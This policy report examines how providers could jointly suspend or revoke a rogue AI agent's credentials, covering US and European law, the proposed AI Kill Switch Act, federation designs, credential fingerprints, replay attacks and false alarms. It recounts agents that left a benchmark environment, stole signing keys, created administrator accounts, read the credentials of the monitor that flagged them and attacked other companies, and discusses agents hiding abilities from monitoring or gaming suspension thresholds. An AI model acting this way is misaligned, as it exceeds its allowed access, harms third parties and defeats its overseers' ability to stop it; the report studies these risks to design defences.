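Rivals can break competition law by agreeing on how to treat customers, but the Act exempts exchanges of threat indicators and help in preventing, investigating or mitigating a cyber threat. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore tell each other about an agent that was moving between their models. The exemption does not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market, so an agreement among developers to shut out a customer permanently would be much harder to defend than a warning about a stolen key.

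The Act lets a company operate defensive measures on its own machines, and on someone else's only with written consent. If OpenAI finds a Hugging Face token in its agents' files, it can report the token, but the Act gives it no right to disable anything at Hugging Face.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring systems and sharing or receiving indicators. It doesn't mention cancelling a customer's access, so an issuer that takes an innocent customer offline because of a mistaken warning would need another defense. The company that sends a warning is therefore better protected than the one that acts on it. The Act also doesn't require companies to share indicators or make them liable for choosing not to take part, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

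These protections were due to expire on December 11, 2026. The Act's original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between renewing it briefly and letting it lapse, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. On November 1, 35 business groups asked for another ten years, arguing that AI lets attackers exploit flaws "at machine speed". The extension is in the House version of the annual defence bill but not the Senate version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only if it includes limits on CISA that he says would protect free speech.

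A lapse would leave warnings legal but remove the guarantee that a company cannot be sued for sending one. Having a lawyer check each message first could easily add more delay than any of the technical steps. A White House task force on AI met on November 12 to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The task force adopted no rule.

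### What contracts allow

A provider's right to cut off a customer comes mostly from their contract, which commonly lets the provider suspend an account that breaks the terms or endangers the provider's systems. The details vary. Google, for example, lets customers opt out of having leaked keys disabled automatically. A court can also block a revocation that the contract allows, as one did for a DigiCert customer.

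Contracts work best when the customer is the agent's operator. If the software firm's agent goes rogue, AWS, OpenAI, GitHub and Slack can each enforce the terms the firm agreed to. Contracts help less when an agent uses a stranger's token, because the stranger may have broken no rule, or only a rule about keeping keys safe. The company that discovers the misuse is often not a party to the stranger's contract, so it can ask the issuer to suspend the account but cannot require it to.

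### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on July 23. It is one of several federal bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law by early December. The details here come from the text dated July 13.

A company falls under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that contains one.
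- It offers that system to others, for example through an API.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security would have to revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Anyone offering a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users' access to it, and shut it down completely. It would also have to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department had identified as a risk. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider both the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and the use of milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

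Four kinds of incident would allow the government to step in:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

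After determining that one of these has happened and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order the company to take proportionate action. The company must preserve the model and its logs, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order, which the department then verifies.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If five days pass without an answer, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

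### Does the bill reach other issuers?

The bill covers some cloud hosts, but mainly as sellers of AI models. AWS offers models from several developers, so Amazon could qualify if it earns enough from them. The government could then order it to cut off a customer's access to a model. It probably could not also order AWS to cancel the access key that customer uses to rent machines, because every capability the bill requires concerns access to the AI system itself. However, the Secretary may order any proportionate action, which leaves some room for argument.

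An order could therefore stop the software firm's agent from using OpenAI's model. The agent's GitHub repository token and Slack bot token would probably keep working, even if the owners of those services sell AI products that the bill covers. A company such as Tailscale, which sells network software, would receive no order. The notice goes to operators and users of the AI system, and the bill does not require a developer to tell other issuers that an agent holds their credentials.

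The sponsors cite the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not have applied to it. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a benchmark test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so the government could argue that the exception did not apply. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Most of the activity also came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, while the bill focuses on systems that a company offers to others.

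### Arguments over a shutdown power

Supporters of the bill include Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who points out that no law guarantees that a developer can shut its system down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that control would speed adoption because customers will trust agents that someone can stop. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll measured support for having that capability, and voters might feel differently about an order that took away a service they relied on.

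Another argument for a specific law is that the government would no longer have to improvise. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had already used an export law, awkwardly, to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. If the government is going to stop AI systems anyway, companies are arguably better off with a procedure that includes appeals.

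*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who observes that ending an agent may be impractical where people depend on it, and that stopping one agent may require action against each of its sub-agents. The bill's milder steps partly answer the first objection, but they don't answer the second if the sub-agents run on other companies' models.

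The definition of loss of control is also very broad. It requires no minimum harm, so a coding agent that rewrote one of its own rules without permission might qualify. Two months before the bill appeared, the Frontier Model Forum warned that broad definitions of reportable incidents produce so many reports that serious incidents get lost among them. Broad definitions matter even more for shutdown orders, because a company must obey a mistaken order while it appeals. Orders must be proportionate, which provides some protection, but the department that issues an order is also the first to decide whether it was justified.

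The most serious practical objection is that an order may come too late or reach the wrong company. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail once an AI system has gained significant control over resources. By then the developer can still refuse to run its model, but it cannot cancel the agent's stolen credentials or recall copies of an open-weight model. This is a reason not to depend on the bill alone, but a developer that can suspend one account quickly would still cut off the agent's access to a leading model, which can be hard to replace.

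### Powers in Europe and the UK

The EU AI Act also concentrates on developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and to restrict their availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall them. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Taking a model off the market is a far broader measure than cutting off one agent, and these powers do not cover the keys that other companies issue.

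The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under security regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies to act when a threat to their systems endangers national security. In principle, ministers could tell a data centre to disconnect the machines an agent was using. That could stop an agent running on an open-weight model, which no order to the model's developer could do. But it could also interrupt service for many honest customers, and tokens copied elsewhere would still work.

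Courts can also compel companies to act, but usually long after the event. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

### Reporting deadlines and the speed of agents

Several laws already require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. Zhang and colleagues compare the reporting deadlines in California's Senate Bill 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (signed in December 2025), and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who don't sign it must show compliance another way.

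The table compares these deadlines with the agents' pace at Hugging Face. The agents took about 17,600 actions in just under 108 hours, or 163 an hour on average.

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Agent actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | About 3,900 |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | About 7,800 |
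| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours | About 11,800 |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | All 17,600 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Any of its four kinds of incident | 15 days | All 17,600 |

The averages understate the problem because more than two-fifths of the actions came on a single day. The EU's five-day limit fits a break-in like the one at Hugging Face best, because nobody's life was at immediate risk and no critical infrastructure failed. The whole attack took less than five days, so a developer that noticed the first action could have waited until the agents had finished and still met the deadline.

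In practice the delay would be longer, because a company can report only what it knows about. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack a week after the attack ended. Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed for months.

Shortening the deadlines in the table would have limited benefit, because these reports go to governments, which use them to oversee companies and look for patterns. A state agency can't cancel a Slack token, even if it receives a report within the hour. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies rushed into filing full reports will send unreliable ones. Issuers need much less information than regulators. A message with the token, the time of misuse and a contact would let an issuer start work while the investigation continued.

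The Forum expects companies to share less with each other if warning another company automatically creates a duty to report to a regulator. The EU Code slightly reduces the fear of reporting by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

### Ending an agent's legal authority

Cancelling an agent's token may not release a firm from deals the agent makes afterwards. Suppose the software firm revokes its agent's authority at 10:00, and at 10:05 the agent orders equipment from a supplier that doesn't know about the revocation. Under common law, a business that has presented someone as its representative can remain bound to a third party who deals with that representative in good faith and without notice that the authority has ended. If courts treat AI agents the same way, the firm may have to pay for the equipment.

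Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a system in which revocation ends an agent's legal authority as well as its access. An official register would tie each agent to a responsible person or company. The agent's contracts would exist partly as code, and a program at each participating company would check every proposed act against the terms before allowing it.

Revocation would then work as follows:

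1. A trigger occurs, such as a breach of contract, an instruction from the responsible person, or an agent copying itself without registering the copy.
2. The system ends the agent's authority and invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents.
3. It sends the revocation to the checking programs at other companies, which refuse the agent's further requests.
4. It records when the authority ended and when the agent actually stopped, so that the parties can measure the gap.

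The contracts would also settle who bears losses during that gap. Parties could agree in advance that a recorded revocation counts as notice. A supplier that accepted an order after its own check failed would then struggle to claim that it reasonably relied on the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a register entry's effect on companies outside the contract would depend on new legislation.

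This is the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives the supplier a reason to check and the firm a reason to revoke early. It has several weaknesses in an emergency. Any notice period in the contract, or period for fixing a breach, must end before revocation takes effect, so the agent could keep its authority for days unless the parties write an exception for emergencies.

The system also depends on participation. Blycha and colleagues concede that it can't prevent someone from copying an open-weight model onto machines outside it. They argue that such a copy would get little from participating companies, which would refuse any agent without a valid registration. But OpenAI's agents used ordinary user tokens at Hugging Face, and a service that accepts such tokens from people would first have to detect that an agent was using one. The proposal has no field results yet, and Blycha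 and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical testing as future work.

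## Can a shared emergency revocation mechanism be built?

Providers could build a shared revocation mechanism from existing technology, and it would work reasonably well against an agent that uses its own accounts. It would work much less well against an agent that uses strangers' keys, because providers have no common way to recognise that agent. As of December 2026, no working mechanism for cancelling an AI agent's credentials across unrelated providers is known.

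Proposals exist for parts of such a mechanism. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI security when your agent crosses multiple independent systems* calls for providers to share risk signals in real time, so that revoking an agent in one place ends its access elsewhere, but this is a goal, not a specification. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft standard for identifying agents, relies on Shared Signals for such warnings, according to API Evangelist. Any participant may subscribe, and should discard its stored tokens when it receives a revocation.

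According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), nobody has gone further because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid, unless a central provider stays in contact with them all. The paper suggests that a standards body with government funding could coordinate the companies, but finds that none has taken on that role.

### A precedent in research computing

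EGI, a federation of research computing centres, has run a shared emergency suspension system for years. A researcher can use one certificate at many independent centres, so a thief who copies it can use it at those centres too. EGI's security team therefore keeps a central list of suspended users on a server at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. National servers copy the list from CERN, and each centre copies it from its national server, as Grenier described in 2022.

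Each round of copying adds a delay. In *Central Emergency Suspension*, Gabriel warned in 2013 that servers refreshed their lists every four hours by default, so a suspension could take up to 12 hours to reach the services that had to enforce it. If those 12 hours represent three rounds of copying, refreshing every five minutes would reduce the maximum delay to 15 minutes.

The list gives the certificate's issuer time to act. According to EGI's *User X509 certificates*, staff can remove a user from the central list about 24 to 36 hours after the issuer revokes the certificate. A scheme for AI agents could likewise use a quick, reversible block while the issuer investigates.

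EGI also tests the system every day. The central server suspends a new test identity, and a monitoring program checks whether the entry has reached the national servers. *Emergency Suspension List* (Brillault, 2016) reported that in February 2016 the program could confirm only one of 30 national servers as working properly. Of the others, 21 had permission problems and eight did not respond. Some of those 29 may still have been copying the list correctly, but EGI could not have known that in an emergency. It also did not monitor the computing centres themselves.

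The system depends on every centre using the same name for a researcher, which has become harder as centres move from certificates to tokens. CERN's *Token Traceability WG Kick Off* records that jobs often carried no individual user's identity, so the only recourse was to ban a whole research community. In later notes, CERN staff expected token issuers to take over blocking users, then asked whether issuers tell one another about problem users. AI providers face the same question and have far less history of working together.

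### Direct links, a federation or a clearing house

Providers could connect in three ways. No published proposal compares them for AI agents, so the comparison here is analysis.

With direct links, each pair of providers makes its own arrangement. For *n* providers, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for 10 providers and 4,950 for 100. A Shared Signals stream carries messages one way, so two-way contact would need 90 streams for 10 providers and 9,900 for 100. The 101st provider would need 100 new arrangements. Large companies that already work together could manage this, but an agent with strangers' keys may turn up at a company they have never dealt with.

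In a federation, each provider registers once and agrees to common message rules. A shared directory lists every member's public keys and emergency address, so any member can check a message from any other. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends this kind of directory for agents in general and gives OpenID Federation, an existing standard, as an example. According to the response, companies now maintain lists of trusted partners and exchange keys by hand, which does not scale.

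Universities already run login federations. eduGAIN, which connects the national ones, has a central security team that coordinates the response when an incident may affect several organisations, while each organisation keeps its own procedures. But rules written for people can be slow. The *Security Delegation Exclusion Policy* of DESY, a German physics laboratory, requires login services that DESY trusts to report security incidents within four hours on workdays. That deadline would not have applied on the agents' busiest day at Hugging Face, which was a Saturday.

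A clearing house is one organisation that receives every warning and forwards it. Each provider needs only one connection, and the clearing house can notice that two companies have reported the same agent. GitHub already does part of this job when it sends leaked keys to hundreds of issuers. But the clearing house learns about every member's incidents, and if it failed, nobody would receive warnings through it.

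| | Direct links | Federation | Clearing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements for 10 providers | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Arrangements for 100 providers | 4,950 | 100 | 100 |
| Speed | One step, if the two companies have a link | One step to any member | Two steps |
| Effect of a failure | One pair loses contact | Without the directory, members rely on stored copies | All warnings stop |
| Who sees a warning | Two companies | The sender and the members it chooses | The clearing house and the recipients |
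| How a provider joins | By agreement with each other provider | By registering and following the common rules | By registering and trusting the operator |

The difference in speed is small, because an extra automated step takes seconds while a person's decision usually takes minutes or hours. Reach and resistance to failure matter more, and on those grounds a federation looks like the best base. However, a sender that doesn't know which company issued a credential still wouldn't know whom to warn. A small clearing house could identify the issuer and keep telephone contacts for companies outside the scheme. If it failed, members could still warn one another directly.

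Members also need a way to verify emergency warnings when the federation's directory is down. The OpenID Foundation says that systems should refuse a connection when they cannot verify the other side, and should not silently fall back on old stored keys. That rule is sensible for granting access, but it could let a directory outage block every member's emergency warnings. Members could instead store a signed copy of the directory with a stated expiry date, perhaps a week away, and fetch changes as they happen. If a member's key were stolen, that member would then have to notify everyone separately and urgently, because the stored copies would still contain the old key.

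### Recognising one agent at several providers

Suppose a cloud host finds that a customer's agent is attacking other companies. The host identifies the agent by an account number and an access key, but Slack and GitHub can't match either to their own accounts. Before they can act, they need to know which of their customers is also the cloud host's customer. Providers could make that connection through the agent's identity, the customer's identity or a stolen credential.

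The February version of *AI-Auth* requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and a cryptographic credential to prove that the agent controls it. Some of the identifiers it allows are unique only within a "trust domain", such as one company. An agent can keep the same identifier when it visits another company, but that company has to record it and know how to check it. The IETF's draft *agent-trust-auth-framework* (2026) covers agents that work across companies but leaves out a global naming system. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes an index in which anyone could look up an agent, and issuers would publish lists of revoked credentials.

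If providers adopted one of these systems, a warning could include the agent's identifier, and each provider could search its records for it. This would help with a hijacked agent that still logs in as itself, but not with an agent using someone else's key, because the service would record the key owner's identity. A rogue agent has no reason to present its own identifier if another credential works without it.

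Agents often lack their own identifiers even in ordinary use. The OpenID Foundation reports that people commonly give their own passwords and keys to agents. Members of the group had seen private equity firms' AI assistants using partners' logins to study possible acquisitions. A provider warned about such an assistant would find only the partner's account, and suspending it would lock out the partner as well as the assistant.

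**Customer checks.** A cloud host can ask for proof of identity before renting out machines, as a bank does before opening an account. If several hosts did this, a warning could include the verified customer's name, and each host could search for other accounts under it. This would make it harder for an operator to move an agent from one host to the next. Most online services ask only for an email address, so the search would find little outside the cloud hosts and payment companies.

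Customer checks can sometimes help with a stranger's key. The service sees the network address a request came from, and if that address belongs to a cloud host, the host can work out which customer rented the machine. During its investigation in July 2026, Hugging Face found the network name of an OpenAI server, and a quick way to match that name to its owner could have told Hugging Face whom to call. But the agents' main base was a Modal customer's machine, so even a perfect identity check there would have led responders to a victim. If an agent routes its traffic through a proxy, as the one that attacked Perplexity did, another company has to answer before anyone can reach the machine.

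Sharing customers' identities also raises a privacy problem that scrambling the identifiers does not solve. If a host shared only a scrambled form of an eight-digit company registration number, anyone could scramble all 100 million possible numbers and find the match.

**Credential fingerprints.** A fingerprint is a string calculated from a credential with a one-way function, or hash. The same credential always gives the same fingerprint, but recovering a long random key from its fingerprint is impractical. Two companies can therefore find out that they hold the same credential by comparing fingerprints, without showing each other the credential.

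GitGuardian's *HasMySecretLeaked building a trustless and secure protocol* describes a working service of this kind. It lets people check whether a secret is among about 22 million that have leaked on GitHub, without telling GitGuardian what the secret is:

1. The user's computer calculates the fingerprint and sends only its first five characters.
2. The service returns every record that begins with those characters. There are about a million possible combinations, so each reply contains about 22 records on average, and GitGuardian has made sure that none contains fewer than eight.
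3. Each record includes a hash of the full fingerprint, which the user's computer compares with its own.
4. The record also gives the web address of the leak, encrypted with the full fingerprint as the key, so only someone who has the secret can read it.

GitGuardian cannot tell which of the 22 records the user was asking about, or whether any of them matched. An emergency list would be much shorter. If responders had found 500 stolen credentials and split them into a million groups, nearly every group would be empty, and a reply would not contain other records to hide the one being checked. It would be simpler to send every member the whole list. At 32 bytes each, 500 fingerprints take up 16 kilobytes, and each issuer could search its own records without revealing anything to the others.

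Sharing a list of fingerprints works for long random keys but not for passwords, because people choose predictable ones. A dishonest member could calculate the fingerprints of common passwords and look for them in the list. GitGuardian reduces this risk with a deliberately slow hash and a limit of five searches a day for anonymous users, but a search limit is useless once members have the whole list. Stolen passwords should therefore go only to the service they belong to.

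When the service is unknown, two parties can use cryptographic methods called private set intersection to find the entries their lists share and learn nothing about the rest. Cloudflare's *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity* rejected these methods for checking passwords, partly because they required much more communication. The extra communication would matter less with a few hundred credentials instead of millions.

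Issuers would also have to calculate each key's shared fingerprint in advance, either when they create the key or the next time a customer uses it. A careful issuer stores only its own hash of each key, and it cannot convert that hash into a fingerprint made with a different function.

If a key's prefix identifies its issuer, sending the key to that issuer is still quickest. Fingerprints are most useful for the many secrets with no recognisable format, and for helping two companies discover that they are investigating the same incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered this manually on July 20. If Hugging Face had circulated fingerprints of the stolen credentials it knew about on July 16, and OpenAI had been searching its agents' files for matches, OpenAI could have learned of its part in the attack up to four days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face had already ended by then, but OpenAI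 might have stopped its other agents before they attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

| Method | Agent uses its own account | Agent uses a stranger's key |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Finds the agent wherever a provider recorded the identifier | Finds only the stranger |
| Customer check | Finds accounts opened under the same verified name | Finds the stranger, and sometimes whoever rented the machine |
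| Credential fingerprint | Finds the credential if someone has a copy | Finds the credential if someone has a copy |

Of the three methods, only fingerprints work as well for other people's keys as for the agent's own. Somebody has to find the credential first, which took Hugging Face extra work because the agents had scrambled their files. Fingerprints also cannot match a token that the agent forges with a stolen signing key, since the issuer has no record of it. A list of tokens that expire after an hour would be out of date almost as soon as members received it.

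### An example with five providers

Suppose the small software firm's agent also uses a fifth service, which sends invoices to the firm's customers, and an outsider hijacks the agent. The cloud host, model developer, code platform and messaging service belong to the shared scheme, but the invoicing company does not. All times are assumptions, in minutes, and today's times for the first four providers are the same as in the earlier example.

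| Provider today | Detect | Identify | Notify | Decide | Take effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | 120 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 141 |
| Model developer | 120 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 151 |
| Code platform | 120 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 210 |
| Messaging service | 120 | 60 | 480 | 120 | 1 | 781 |
| Invoicing service | 120 | 60 | 720 | 240 | 60 | 1,200 |

Today's cut-off time is 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. The scheme shortens the middle three stages for its members, but it does not detect anything by itself or change how members' servers handle a cancelled token.

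| Provider under the scheme | Detect | Identify | Notify | Decide | Take effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | 120 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 134 |
| Model developer | 120 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 139 |
| Code platform | 120 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 60 | 198 |
| Messaging service | 120 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 139 |
| Invoicing service (outside) | 120 | 60 | 720 | 240 | 60 | 1,200 |

The cut-off time is still 20 hours because the invoicing company hasn't joined. By this measure, a single non-member cancels out the whole improvement. If the company joined and performed as well as the code platform, the cut-off time would fall to 198 minutes (3.3 hours).

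The measure understates the scheme's effect, because the agent still loses access to four of its five providers within 198 minutes. The time it keeps access, added up across all five providers, is 2,483 minutes today and 1,810 under the scheme, a reduction of 27 per cent. If all five providers joined, the total would be 808 minutes.

The risk from the outside service depends on what the agent can do there. If the invoicing service only lets it draft invoices that a person must approve, a 20-hour delay may be tolerable. If the service also stores a token for the firm's code repository, the agent can use that token to get back into the code platform after being cut off. The code platform then has to find and cancel a credential that was not in the original warning.

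A scheme could help even with companies that never join. If the clearing house had an emergency telephone number for the invoicing company and reached someone in one hour instead of 12, the cut-off time would fall to 540 minutes. This may be the cheapest improvement, since the invoicing company would need no new software.

Removing people from the decision would save little time in this example. If every member acted on warnings automatically, the slowest member's time would drop from 198 minutes to 183. Letting the code platform's tokens expire within a minute would save much more, leaving 139 minutes, of which detection would take 120. Detection was also OpenAI's slowest stage in July 2026.

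### Forged, replayed and missing orders

A mechanism that can cut off an agent can also cut off an honest company, so attackers would have reason to misuse it. Digital signatures stop outsiders from forging a member's order, but an attacker could still record a genuine order and send it again. Suppose a provider suspends a customer on Monday in response to an order, then learns that the order was a mistake and restores access on Tuesday. On Wednesday an attacker could resend the order, which still has a valid signature, and get the customer suspended again.

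Expiry times and unique message numbers stop most replays. A sequence number adds protection by identifying the latest order. Liu and colleagues tested revocation on 16 AWS machines. Each notice carried a sequence number, and a gateway rejected any notice older than the one it had. The tests assumed that an attacker could neither forge a signature nor alter a sequence number, so they did not cover the theft of a member's signing key.

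Replaying an order to restore access would be worse, since it could let a rogue agent back in. *OpenAgenet* recommends that every status change identify the credential, its old and new status, the reason, the time and the place in the sequence. A provider could then reject an order to restore a "suspended" credential that its own records list as revoked. The design also treats restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one as different operations, so permission to do one doesn't have to include permission to do the other.

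An attacker might instead block an order. If a member receives orders 41 and 43, it knows to ask for 42, but it cannot tell that 44 is missing until 45 arrives. Regular test orders, similar to EGI's daily test entry, could help. If the scheme sent a harmless one every five minutes, a member that received nothing for ten minutes would know something was wrong.

Members could also pass revocation orders along themselves. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed revocation statement that anyone can check without contacting the issuer. A provider could accept such a statement from any other member, even if the clearing house is offline. A valid statement proves who revoked the credential, but not that every provider has received the statement.

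### If someone takes over the mechanism

EGI warns in its documentation that an attacker with privileged access to a national suspension server could block every job sent to the centres that rely on it. A clearing house able to suspend accounts at a hundred providers would be a far more attractive target, and either a person or an agent could take it over. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents stole signing keys, created administrator accounts and read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them. An agent with the same access to an emergency system could suspend the accounts of the people trying to stop it.

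The safest protection is to give the clearing house no power to issue orders. It could forward warnings signed by members, and each recipient would check the member's signature. Someone who took over the clearing house could then delay, hide or read warnings, but not forge them. *VERA*, the scheme for withdrawing one agent's authorisation of another, similarly requires that a service be able to use signed evidence it already holds to check what to cut off.

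A thief who controlled a member's signing key could still send false warnings in that member's name. Recipients could limit the damage by accepting only a few suspensions per hour from each sender and letting each one lapse unless the sender renews it. With a limit of 20 an hour and suspensions that last two hours, a thief could keep at most about 40 of a provider's customers suspended at once. The limit would also slow the response to a real attack that used thousands of stolen keys, so a person would need a way to raise it.

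Members also need a way to exclude a member that an attacker controls. Under DESY's policy, if a login service it trusts, or any institution behind that service, is compromised, DESY refuses everyone whose credentials derive from it. Applied to a large cloud host, that rule would cut off thousands of honest customers. In an emergency scheme, the other members would normally only need to ignore the compromised member's warnings, and could keep accepting its customers' credentials.

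An attacker might be able to exploit a mechanism that reacts predictably without breaking into anything. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that automatic circuit-breakers suit accidents, but that an AI system deliberately resisting control will adapt, so responders need a planned series of escalating measures. The paper is about catastrophes, but the point applies to smaller incidents. An agent that knew what triggered a suspension could stay just below the threshold, or plant evidence to get a competitor or a security team suspended.

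Even if a list of stolen credentials is circulated in secret, it can still reveal to the thief which ones the responders have found, because the thief may be inside a member's network. For example, OpenAI would have been an obvious founding member of any such scheme, and its agents had administrator access to some of its systems for more than a week. Issuers should therefore suspend the credentials on a new list within minutes of receiving it, before an agent that has read the list can use or replace them.

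## What rules would a shared mechanism need?

A shared mechanism could suspend accounts at many companies within minutes, so its members would have to agree in advance who may trigger it, what evidence they need and how long a suspension lasts. Most published proposals concern government orders to stop an AI model or a data centre. Adapting them to credentials takes some guesswork, and the adaptations suggested here are this report's own analysis.

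A shared mechanism can borrow little from existing rules. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. None of them fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

### Who may send an order?

| Sender | Strongest case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
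| Issuer | It can check its own records, and its contract usually allows suspension | It sees only what happens on its own service |
| Victim | It often notices the harm first, as Hugging Face did | It may not know whose agent is responsible, and anyone can claim to be a victim |
| Model developer | It can read what the agent was told and what it wrote | It has commercial reasons to keep quiet about its own agents and to report a rival's |
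| Neutral body | It has no customers to protect and no rivals to harm | It depends on others for all its information |
| Government | It can compel a company that refuses, and courts can review what it does | It may act for political reasons |

A shared mechanism would need a named person on duty at each member company to send warnings, rather than relying on anybody to trigger a stop. Perez points out that any passer-by may press an escalator's red button because the danger is obvious and pressing the button is usually safe. When an agent is using a valid token, the danger is not obvious and stopping the agent is not usually safe. Letting anybody press a button also doesn't guarantee that somebody will. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

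A South Korean law spreads shutdown power across many officials by letting the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubts that this could work in a real emergency, because no institution is responsible for making it work.

A reasonable compromise is to let any member request a short suspension, but let only the issuer revoke credentials. The neutral body could request suspensions for victims outside the scheme. A government could request suspensions on the same terms as a member, and would need its ordinary legal powers for anything more.

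### What evidence should a request need?

Published proposals set very different standards for when a government may act. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed letting a UK minister shut down a data centre on "reasonable grounds to believe" that an AI system was contributing to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, lets the government act only after determining that a listed incident "has occurred". The American test gives companies more protection from mistaken orders, but it stops the government from acting before an incident happens.

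A third approach is to count violations. According to Perez, a Chinese technical document tells AI services to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. A computer can apply such a rule instantly and in the same way to everyone, but an agent that knows the limits can stay under them.

For credentials, the standard for acting on a warning could depend on what the recipient can check. If a warning contains a stolen key, the issuer can look it up. If it contains the times and addresses of harmful requests, the recipient can compare them with its own logs. If it contains only a detector's score, the recipient has to trust the sender, which should justify at most a brief suspension.

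The June 2026 export order against Anthropic led to a dispute over what evidence such an order needs. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards on two models but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The sender of an emergency request can't include a full technical case, but can state what the agent did, when, and whom to call.

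### The false-alarm problem

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the scheme's members host one million agents and ten misbehave on a given day. A detector catches 95 per cent of the misbehaving agents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest.

| | Agents | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 10 | 9.5 |
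| Behaving properly | 999,990 | About 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | About 1,010 |

If *p* is the share of agents that misbehave, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged agent really is misbehaving is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here, about one alarm in 106 (0.94 per cent) would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest agent in 105,000.

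A second check is easier to build than a detector that good. Suppose a second test catches 95 per cent of the misbehaving agents that the first one flagged and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the honest ones. About nine true alarms and ten false ones remain, so nearly half are now true. However, the two tests together miss about one misbehaving agent a day instead of one every two days. The improvement depends on the tests making different mistakes. Two detectors that read the same log would probably both flag the same unusual but harmless task.

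These odds apply to detectors that scan everyone, not to a company that has found its own stolen keys in an agent's files.

### Suspend first, revoke later

With 1,000 false alarms a day, permanent revocation on the first alarm would be intolerable. If each honest customer needed eight hours to rebuild its connections, the scheme would waste 8,000 hours of work a day. A 15-minute suspension would cost the same customers 250 agent-hours in total. A graded scheme might look like this:

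| Step | Who decides | What stops working | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | A detector, or a member's request | One credential, or only its most dangerous permissions | 15 minutes |
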